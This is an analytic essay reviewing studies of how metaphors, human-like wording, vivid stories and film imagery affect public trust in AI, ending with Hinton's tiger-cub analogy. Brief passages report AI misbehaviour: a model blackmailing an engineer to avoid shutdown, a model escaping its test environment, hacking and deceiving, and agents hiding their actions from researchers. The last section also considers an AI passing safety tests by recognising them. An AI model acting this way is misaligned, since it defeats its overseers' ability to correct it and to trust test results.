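The finding fits an earlier one about trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, such as two AI tutors. One product in each pair, chosen at random, was described in human-like wording. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times, which is not significantly different from an even split.

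The overall difference was small, but preferences varied by product. People preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but in the first of the two studies they preferred plain descriptions of drones. Their comments were mostly about the products themselves. Some participants distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. Because the survey made everyone choose, it could not measure whether human-like wording raised or lowered trust in both products at once.

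Plain wording also misled a few people. Inie and colleagues replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks" in the description of a legal product. One participant chose that product, reasoning that it "doesn't use neural networks" and was therefore probably more accurate. Readers also draw conclusions from the words that replace a metaphor.

Experiments on blame have had more positive results. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an artwork as made either by an AI artist or by a human artist using AI as a tool. Readers of the first version rated the AI as more human-like and held it more responsible for the outcome. They held the human artist less responsible, but they gave more responsibility to the technologist who had created the algorithm.

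Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested a more harmful case. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error". In the other, it generated the bad recommendation. Average blame for the AI was nearly the same, at 49.9 and 49.1 on a scale up to 100. The researchers found an effect only when they took account of the students' experience with AI. The "made an error" wording increased blame for the AI among students with little experience but not among those with more.

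The statistical model showed less blame for the company in the active version, although the simple average was higher in that version (72 compared with 69). This result is suggestive at best, because there were so few students and the effect appears only in the more complicated analysis.

The results of the blame experiments may differ from those of Hou and colleagues because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. Epstein and colleagues and Petersen and Almor asked about the system and incident they had just described. Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general, or about new scenarios such as a restaurant chatbot that gets an allergy question wrong. Wording could plausibly affect how people read one story without changing what they believe about AI in general. If so, human-like or predatory wording might matter more in a news report or courtroom account of a single accident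 than in a general debate about AI.

None of these experiments studied practitioners, but findings about experience are relevant to them. Petersen and Almor think that people who already have a working picture of AI are less likely to adopt the one the wording suggests. They cite a study in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when a text said that it "waits patiently" during the lunch break than when the text said that someone switched it to idle. A similar study with technology students found no such effect, which would suggest that engineers are fairly resistant to this kind of language. In the Dr. A.I. study, however, the effect on blame for the company was, if anything, stronger in the experienced group. That group consisted of students who rated their experience above about 20 out of 100.

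### Human-like wording as a stand-in for predators

Predator metaphors present AI as an agent with aims of its own, and the verbs that Hou and colleagues edited also present it as an agent, as when a model "wants" or "decides" something. If describing an AI system as having a mind were enough to make people fear it, the human-like wording should have made them more worried about losing control, but there was no clear sign that it did.

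But a tiger also threatens people, while most of the human-like wording in the packets was friendly. Recommendation systems "provide a hand with marketing", and chatbots answer questions and write poems. Readers could accept all of this and conclude that AI is clever and helpful. The human-like wording also doesn't suggest a remedy, whereas people know what to do with a dangerous animal. And many readers may not notice "learn" and "understand", because they are ordinary words for computers, while "tiger" still stands out.

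Some evidence suggests that agent wording matters more when the subject is a threat. Petersen and Almor cite experiments in which people held radon gas or obesity more responsible when the grammar made it the active party, and others in which similar wording made educational material about viruses more persuasive. These threats are closer to a predator than a helpful chatbot is, though none of the experiments is about AI.

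In the Hou experiment, the human-like packet about language models mentioned a rogue superintelligence only in passing. The warning packet was the only one mainly about the dangers of AI, and it often presented AI systems as agents. It described models that "intentionally choose harmful actions" and insiders who fear they are "releasing something dangerous into the wild". It also reported specific incidents and an expert's regrets. The experiment had no plainly worded version of the same warnings, so the half-point shifts could have come from the incidents, the expert, the language or a combination. Most other experiments on messages about AI risk have varied the pictures and stories rather than the wording alone.

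## Menacing pictures, vivid stories and real incidents in messages about AI risk

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of a predator, animal or monster metaphor for AI. Researchers have tested pictures of evil robots, stories about victims, alarming articles and reports of a real incident. Unlike the crime experiments, most of these studies are about AI itself. But the frightening version of a message usually also contains different claims from the version it is compared with.

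Two studies come close to testing how menacing metaphors affect judgments of AI risk. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev tested students' reactions to a frame labeled "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science". All three names stand for a story in which a technology gets out of control and causes a disaster, so the test can't show what the monster adds. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the metaphors people use for AI are associated with their trust in it, but people who already distrust AI may choose darker metaphors.

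### Robots from the movies

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed people images of mechanical monsters. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

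The researchers also varied the pictures at random. Some people saw Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and Apple's Siri logo, some saw two real personal robots, and some saw no picture. The rest saw a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films) and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

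Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one, a small difference (d = 0.17). Neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence, whose support averaged 2.50.

The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. About 500 people saw each set, so a simple comparison would have had about a 75% chance of detecting an effect as large as the text's.

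The pictures did, however, matter a little in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one. That gap of half a point doesn't show the usual effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest. Still, text and picture matched best in these two groups, and chance would rarely make exactly those two the extremes.

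Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what a picture on its own implied about AI. A picture of the Terminator might just remind someone of a film they enjoyed. If so, a drawing of a monster would have more effect beside an argument that AI is dangerous than alone. The researchers called their frightening sentence "Pandora's box", but it mentioned neither a box nor a monster.

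### From one sentence to a whole article

A single sentence is a weak experimental treatment. An experiment published in 2025 in the same journal, *Science Communication*, used mock news articles of just over 400 words. The researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. One article described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The other warned of harms in the same areas, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. A comparison group read only a definition of AI.

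The unfavorable article had the larger effect. On a seven-point scale, its readers expected AI's effects on daily life to be 0.80 points worse than the comparison group did, while readers of the favorable article expected them to be 0.40 points better. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points after the unfavorable article and rose by 0.24 after the favorable one. The paper reports these same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

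Views on regulation moved much less. The unfavorable article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the favorable article did not significantly lower it. The unfavorable article also raised agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, by 0.31 points.

These effects are probably somewhat overestimated. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't screen the comparison group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more attentive than the comparison group. The articles also combined many arguments, so the results, like those from Hou and colleagues' warning packet, show that a page or more of bad news can change opinions of AI but not which part of it does so.

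Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment, on 2,142 Americans. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

### One victim or many

People who defend images such as the tiger often assume that being easy to picture makes them persuasive. The best evidence on vividness in messages about AI comes from an honors thesis led by Tabi Ward. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the study, which recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one that followed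 an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to keep length and tone consistent.

Concern about AI rose after every story, but it rose slightly more after the stories about one person (a difference of 0.06 points on the researchers' scale, p = 0.016).

Ward and colleagues measured two possible reasons for it: how vivid the story seemed, and how controllable the risk seemed. They then ran a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a measured reason (the indirect effect) and whatever is left over (the direct effect):

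total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

−0.06 = −0.02 + (−0.04)

The numbers are negative because the researchers coded an individual victim as 1 and statistical victims as 2, so a minus sign means less concern after the statistics. The indirect effect is the change in vividness from one version to the other, multiplied by the change in concern that goes with each extra point of vividness. Vividness accounted for almost all of the −0.04, and perceived control for almost none.

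One figure caption contradicts this account. It describes the stories about identifiable victims as "LESS vivid" than the statistical ones, and it uses the codes 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2. The caption is probably wrong. If the statistical stories had been more vivid, the indirect effect could be negative only if vividness made people less concerned, which is the opposite of what Ward and colleagues conclude.

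Their claim that vividness "fully mediated" the effect is too strong for a different reason. The direct effect of −0.02 was not significant, but its standard error was 0.03, so the data are compatible with a direct effect as large as the whole difference. In addition, the researchers randomized the type of victim but not the vividness. Readers alarmed by a story for some other reason may have rated it as more vivid afterwards.

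The researchers recommend analogies that are easy to imagine, such as comparing many copies of an AI system to a population of billions, but they had not tested any. A tiger cub analogy might be as vivid as a story about a person harmed by a deepfake, but it has no victim, and the experiment can't separate the effect of vividness from the effect of having a victim. A vivid story can cause concern even if it hasn't happened. The story that readers found most compelling, about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports.

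Readers may also respond more to stories about themselves. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a future with different policies. In two preregistered experiments, on science funding (1,007 people) and satellite security (894 people), these personal stories made the risk feel closer than an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. Neither experiment was about AI risk, and a risk can feel closer without seeming more likely.

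### Extinction and present harms

Human extinction is hard to tell as a story about one victim. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a 2025 paper by the think tank CFG with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. According to the paper, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, see no connection between extinction and their own lives, and worry more about closer harms such as losing a job. Critics separately complain that extinction warnings distract people from what AI is already doing.

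Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ more in content than in tone.

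The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The changes relative to the control group were:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
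| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI can cause them | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| They are likely within ten years | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven changes points towards distraction. Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted the p-values, because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the only clear result in the table was the rise of 0.18. The third experiment found no fall, and it deserves more weight than the second because it was larger and asked each person to rate every statement rather than one of each kind.

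People in every group in the third experiment also considered present harms more likely than catastrophes, even after reading about catastrophes. This result fits CFG's view of what worries people, though it doesn't show which message would get them to act.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about governments and funders, because people can rate every risk as more worrying, while a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Freire and colleagues also see the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and political agendas.

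### An incident instead of a warning

Campaigners who want people to take catastrophic risks seriously can cite experts, describe a scenario or point to something that has happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares citing experts with pointing to real events. Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to record their moment-to-moment responses.

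In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

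Engagious gives neither scores nor the number of participants, and focus groups are small. The script also changed in other ways. The August version replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing, which did better, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The incident probably helped, since it answers the objection that nothing like this has ever happened, but the groups can't show by how much. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's finding that the messenger hardly matters helps little here, because a scientist and a journalist differ less from each other than either does from an executive warning about his own product.

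Participants in August also began to mention films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The script had mentioned Hollywood, so it is unclear whether the incident alone would have brought them to mind. In Bingaman's experiment, a picture of the Terminator had an effect only when the text beside it matched, and an account of a real escape would be much stronger than one sentence about the end of humanity.

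The policy finding gives more reason to doubt that fear is necessary. In July, participants supported all six proposals in the script whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures. The 2025 news articles similarly changed opinions of AI much more than demand for regulation. If many people already want these rules, a frightening image can add little support.

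### Explaining AI to calm people down

Other communicators want to reduce fear of an AI takeover. The nonprofit FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and to add that it has no awareness or consciousness. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure people who had expected AI to take over. The institute counts that as a success because the conversation then turned to biased data and the people who build the systems.

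A program does not need to be conscious to delete files or break into a server, so it is doubtful to infer, as the reassurance does, that people can control AI because it isn't conscious. The definition also fits a loan-scoring system better than it fits an agent that writes and runs its own commands.

The research is older than the publication date suggests. FrameWorks says it surveyed 7,867 American adults in three surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. It also says it refined the survey texts after group discussions in August 2023, so some of the surveys may have taken place later than stated. The last interviews took place in August 2024, so even the latest participants were judging AI before agents became common.

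FrameWorks tested several metaphors for AI, but none was an animal or a monster. Its interviews compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves, and its surveys included an echo and data mining. People who read texts that used "amplify" agreed about 4% less that AI is unbiased than a group that read nothing. The "echo" text increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which was not significant, but a version that added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people increased it by 6.5%. Both versions contained the echo, so the added claim about power probably accounted for most of the larger increase.

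Two of the survey texts are almost the same apart from the metaphor. In one, AI results "echo" society's biases, and in the other they "amplify" them. Comparing the two directly would have come close to testing a single metaphor for AI, but FrameWorks reports only how each compared with no text.

### A vivid scenario for experts

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public. In contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Each was randomly assigned a short reading. One was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Others came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and from Bill Joy, who wrote an influential warning about other technologies. The baseline reading was a *Wired* article about AI that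 did not mention extinction or superhuman systems.

The experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and they responded to the vivid scenario much as they did to the *Wired* article. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

This is the closest thing to a test of vivid warnings on practitioners, but it is weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size would miss even an effect of half a standard deviation more than half the time. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and they may have had firmer opinions than the rest.

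The beliefs of Field's respondents fell into two clusters, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent, closer to a species than to software. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. Field thinks skeptics may know the cartoon version of the danger, such as the Terminator, better than the technical one. Worry could also come first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about oversight. Asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

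## The animals and monsters the public names for AI

In the experiments described so far, participants reacted to an image someone else had chosen. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for their own by having them complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They recruited the participants between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About one answer in 40 was an animal or a character from folklore, and many of the animals were friendly.

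The researchers asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works". With that wording, people are likely to describe a mechanism, so someone who fears AI might still have answered "a calculator". More people would probably have named monsters if the question had been about where AI is heading.

Cheng and colleagues' sample was younger and more educated than American adults as a whole, though they call it nationally representative. People aged 65 or over made up less than 3% of most monthly samples, compared with about a fifth of American adults. About two thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly twice the national share.

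### Sorting 11,790 metaphors

After the researchers removed invalid answers, including 276 that closely resembled ChatGPT's, 11,790 metaphors remained. A language model turned each metaphor into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups.

The researchers discussed these clusters and merged them into 20 groups. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover answer to the group whose average it most resembled, if the two were similar enough. About 10% of the answers remained ungrouped.

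The table shows some of the groups. The last column gives the correlation between a group's monthly share and time, so a positive number means that the image became more common:

| Image | People | Share of answers | Correlation with time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 1,233 | 10.5% | unclear |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10.1% | −0.48 (not significant) |
| Assistant | 941 | 8.0% | 0.63 |
| Robot | 886 | 7.5% | 0.72 |
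| Friend | 286 | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Animal | 210 | 1.8% | −0.21 (not significant) |
| God | 141 | 1.2% | 0.66 |
| Folklore | 78 | 0.7% | 0.40 (not significant) |
| Thief | 57 | 0.5% | 0.25 (not significant) |

The correlation for "tool" is unclear. The paper gives it as 0.91 and not significant, but with 12 monthly values, any correlation above about 0.58 would be significant.

The animal and folklore groups did not change detectably, but they were so small that only a big change would have shown up. On average, about 18 people a month named an animal and six or seven named a folklore character. The direction of the folklore trend is also uncertain because the paper has at least one sign error. "Mirror" becomes more common in the paper's table but is described in the text as becoming less common.

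### Pets, wolves and a golem

Many of the animal metaphors that Cheng and colleagues quote involve dogs, and people mostly used them to explain training. One participant described teaching a dog a single task until the dog got it right every time, then trusting it with other tasks because it had "learned some rules". Another compared AI to a "brilliant companion pet" that wants to please. A third wrote that humans and AI are "just different breeds of parrots", which may echo critics' phrase "stochastic parrot".

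A few people were more wary. One called AI a "tame wolf", cool but potentially dangerous, which is close to Hinton's tiger cub. Another described AI as a gentle and loving dog that might suddenly bite.

The metaphors in the folklore group range from fairy godmothers to the Antichrist. One person called AI a "wolf in sheep's clothing" that looks innocent but will have dire consequences. Another chose the golem of Jewish legend, a figure that people bring to life, and predicted that it would "inevitably turn on its creator". The person who chose the Antichrist expected AI to begin as a friend, become an overlord and eventually have no need of people.

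The wolf in sheep's clothing is in the folklore group and the tame wolf is in the animal group, so neither group is a count of predators. Other groups also contain frightening images. The Terminator is under "robot", a runaway train is under "future shaper", and the "god" group includes someone who considered AI the biggest threat to our existence after nuclear proliferation. Cheng and colleagues do not count threatening answers separately, so the share of Americans who think of AI as a dangerous creature could be well below the folklore and animal groups' total of 2.4%, or somewhat above it.

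### Scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence

To measure how human-like an answer made AI sound, the researchers used a language model that fills in missing words. It replaced "AI" with a pronoun, and they compared the probabilities:

human-likeness = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") / probability of "it"]

A score above zero counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a much more probable sentence than "It is a teacher".

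By this measure, "animal" was the fourth most human-like of the 20 groups, behind only "friend", "god" and "teacher", and "folklore" came fifth. "Animal" probably ranked so high partly because English speakers often call a pet "he" or "she". It is also hard to tell from pronouns which human trait people have in mind. In their experiment on wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and colleagues separated feeling, thinking and perceiving from having goals and desires. That distinction matters for predator metaphors because someone who worries about a predator is mainly worried about its goals.

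To score answers for warmth, Cheng and colleagues took a long list of words that earlier research had linked to warmth or coldness. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words. An answer's warmth score, from −1 to 1, measures how closely its embedding points in the resulting direction. They scored competence the same way.

Every group except "thief" had a positive average for warmth. But the method scores a text's general meaning and can miss a threat. It scored the dog that might suddenly bite as warm, presumably because the answer also contained "gentle" and "loving". So the animal group's positive score is weak evidence that people who named an animal felt safe with AI.

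Over the whole period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. The percentage exaggerates the rise in warmth because the group averages were all close to zero. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. If Americans increasingly saw AI as a living thing during these months, they mostly pictured a helpful person.

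### Later surveys and other countries

Researchers have since asked related questions, but none that would show whether animal images have become more common in the United States. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 4% gave a negative opinion of AI. Hardly anyone would name an animal when asked for a technology, so the survey can't be used to update the 1.8% figure. It suggests that only a minority of Americans still think first of fictional robots, even though 48% had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 33% in 2023.

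In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, Özbay (2026) used almost the same unfinished sentence as Cheng and colleagues, but asked about generative AI. The 332 students, aged 14 to 18, completed it by hand in their classrooms in the Turkish city of Artvin in late 2025. The largest categories were sources of knowledge such as encyclopedias (18.4%), human minds (17.8%), teachers (12.3%) and assistants (12.0%). The risk and ethics category, which included a weapon, medicine and a trash bin, made up 4.8%.

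The only predator among Özbay's examples is a cheetah, which he lists with BMW and Mercedes as an image of power, speed or quality. A cheetah can evidently suggest admiration as easily as fear, depending on which of its features people have in mind. The sample is small and comes from four schools, and students in a classroom may think of encyclopedias and teachers more readily than they would at home. The category totals add up to 312, so 20 answers are unaccounted for.

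American figures may not carry over to other countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports how 1,100 people in ten countries judged a chatbot they had talked to. Users in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it more human-like (3.98 on average) than users in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Across all ten countries, 75% rated it at least somewhat "conscious".

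The metaphors people choose may also depend on their language. According to an article on the blog Making Science Public (2026), English metaphors for AI tend to be practical, such as "tool" or "assistant", while Italian ones draw more on philosophy and mythology. The comparison covers published language, so it doesn't show how many Italians picture AI as a monster.

### Trust and willingness to use AI

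After giving their metaphor, participants in the American study rated their trust in AI from 1 to 5 and their willingness to adopt it from 1 to 7. The trust questions covered whether AI would be accurate, benefit most people and be safe to use. The adoption questions included whether people would depend on AI's decisions and share their feelings with it.

Cheng and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict these ratings. They added information in three steps, and the table shows how much of the variation the model explained after each one:

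| Information in the model | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographics, date and use of AI tools | 12% | 10% |
| The same, plus the metaphor's group | 15% | 13% |
| The same, plus human-likeness, warmth and competence | 21% | 18% |

The last row contains the paper's main figures, an r squared of 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for adoption. An r squared of 0.21 means the model accounts for 21% of the variance in people's trust ratings, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around the average. The other 79% comes from things the model leaves out. Using the model to predict a person's trust would typically give an error about 11% smaller than guessing the average for everyone, since √0.79 ≈ 0.89.

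Cheng and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the metaphors and scores "strongly predict" trust and adoption. More than half of the variation their model explains was already explained before they added the metaphors. Adding the group each person's metaphor belonged to explained only about three percentage points more.

"Thief" had the clearest link with distrust. People who chose it rated their trust 0.60 points lower and their willingness to adopt AI 0.69 points lower, while people who chose "god" or "brain" gave higher ratings. The differences for folklore were −0.05 for trust and −0.18 for willingness to adopt, and neither was significant. The folklore group had only 78 people and included both fairy godmothers and the Antichrist, so these results provide almost no evidence about people who think of AI as a monster.

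The published results have no figure for the animal group, probably because it was the baseline for the other groups. Statistical software often uses the first category in alphabetical order as the baseline. If the animal group was the baseline, people who compared AI to an animal trusted it about as much as people who called it a tool, with a difference of 0.01 points. That would make sense, since many of the animals in the group were pets.

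The demographic differences are hard to reduce to one pattern. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, by 0.22 points. Participants who were not white also gave more human-like metaphors, and they trusted AI slightly more than white participants. So did older participants, though in this sample "older" means over 37 and very few were retired. "Genie" was more common among women and people of color, while "search engine", "synthesizer" and "computer" were more common among men and white people. Neither "animal" nor "folklore" was among the top three metaphors listed for any of eight combinations of gender and ethnicity.

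### Which comes first, the image or the attitude?

Calling AI a thief might make a person distrust it. But an illustrator who already distrusts AI, because a company trained a model on her drawings, would also be likely to call it a thief. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations, because they questioned different people each month, each only once.

People's experience with AI could also produce both the image they choose for it and their attitude toward it. In a 2026 survey, Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions*, one respondent said AI was like a friend because it understands them, advises them, and helps with e-mails and job applications. The help presumably came first and led to both the trust and the word "friend".

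Cheng and colleagues made the problem worse by scoring the whole answer, which could include the reason after "because". That reason is often an opinion about AI. One participant compared AI to a "trusted professor" that always has the right answer, and participants also answered a trust question about whether AI's output would be accurate. Part of the link between metaphor and trust therefore probably comes from participants giving the same opinion twice.

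The order of the questions may have added to the link between metaphors and trust. Everyone wrote a metaphor before rating their trust, and a person who has just typed "thief" may feel some pressure to give a matching rating. The researchers mention this possibility but don't think it undermines their findings. They could have tested it by asking half the participants about trust first.

Even so, Cheng and colleagues advise designers and business leaders to be careful with figurative language because it may affect how people use AI. They cite the Addison experiments as showing that the virus metaphor made people prefer rehabilitation to punishment, though most of the virus group in 2011 still favored enforcement. They also warn that "friend" and "assistant" are associated with higher trust, but neither was significantly associated with it in their own model.

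Of the experiments on AI, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* gives the advice some support, but the one by Hou and colleagues gives it little. Metaphors probably affect people's trust in AI, and that trust probably affects which metaphors they use, but nobody has measured either effect for an animal or a monster. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people an image, or by following the same people for a year to see whether their metaphor or their trust changes first.

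Predators are rare in these answers, but the image may still affect people who hear it. Few people would probably call crime a "beast" unprompted, yet in some of the Addison experiments, reading the word changed participants' answers. Most people who picture AI as a dangerous animal may have got the idea from somebody else, and the best-known versions come from scientists.

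## Hinton's tiger cub and other images of a stronger species

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, compared AI to a tiger cub in an April 2025 CBS interview. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says people are like the owner of a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He called this the best way to understand the situation "emotionally". He also put the chance that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10% to 20%. According to Nolan, in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton called that figure a "wild guess". He thought nearly all experts would agree only that the probability lies between 1% and 99%.

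Hinton has kept using the image. At a July 2025 session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said the cub "can already blackmail you", referring to tests in which a model threatened an engineer who was going to turn it off. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether there was a 20% chance of the tiger eating its owner within 20 years, and Hinton said that seemed like a good bet. In September 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV headlined another interview with him *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026).

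Hinton's estimate has stayed much the same, but the outcome it refers to has changed. On CBS it was the chance that AI takes control. In a June 2025 podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), it was the chance that AI wipes people out, and Hinton said the number was "just gut". Lichtenberg's *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (2026) gives it as the chance of extinction within 30 years. These outcomes should not all have the same probability, because an AI could take control and leave people alive. If the chance of a takeover were 15% and one takeover in three killed everybody, the chance of extinction by that route would be 5%.

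### The tiger cub as an argument

Written out in steps, the comparison says:

1. The animal is docile now.
2. It will grow much stronger than its owner.
3. Its nature will show only when it has grown.
4. So the owner should give it up, or be very sure that it will never want to kill.

The first step fits less well than it did in 2025. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton saying that the agents were instructed to exploit a software flaw, but also worked out how to collaborate and how to hide what they had done from researchers. Someone who pictures AI as a cub may expect all the danger to come later.

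The second step is probably right about strength but misleading about growth. A cub gets bigger whatever its owner decides, but a stronger AI model appears only when a company decides to train one. Companies could decide not to, although competition makes that hard. This would change if AI systems began to develop their own successors without human help, a stage that Hinton thinks is close, according to Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. People also know roughly how big an adult tiger is, whereas there is no known limit to how strong AI could become.

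The argument depends mostly on its third step, which assumes what it needs to prove. People know that tigers kill from having seen adult tigers. Evolution gave tigers a drive to hunt that a kind owner can't remove, whereas a language model's dispositions come from its training, which developers can change. Hinton relies on this when he says that companies should choose training data carefully. Lichtenberg reports him asking whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

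Still, part of the third step holds without the tiger comparison, because good behavior from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. A cub that has never been able to kill its owner has not shown any restraint. A capable AI might also recognize a test and behave well to pass it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model has acceptable aims, and that such a model always passes the safety test. If a model with bad aims would also pass 95% of the time, then after a pass the chance that the aims are acceptable is

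0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.81

The developer has learned almost nothing from the test. If a model with bad aims passed only half the time, the answer would be 0.89, and several independent tests of that kind would be quite reassuring. So the argument is a reason to build tests that a badly trained model would fail, but it does not show that the model is bad.

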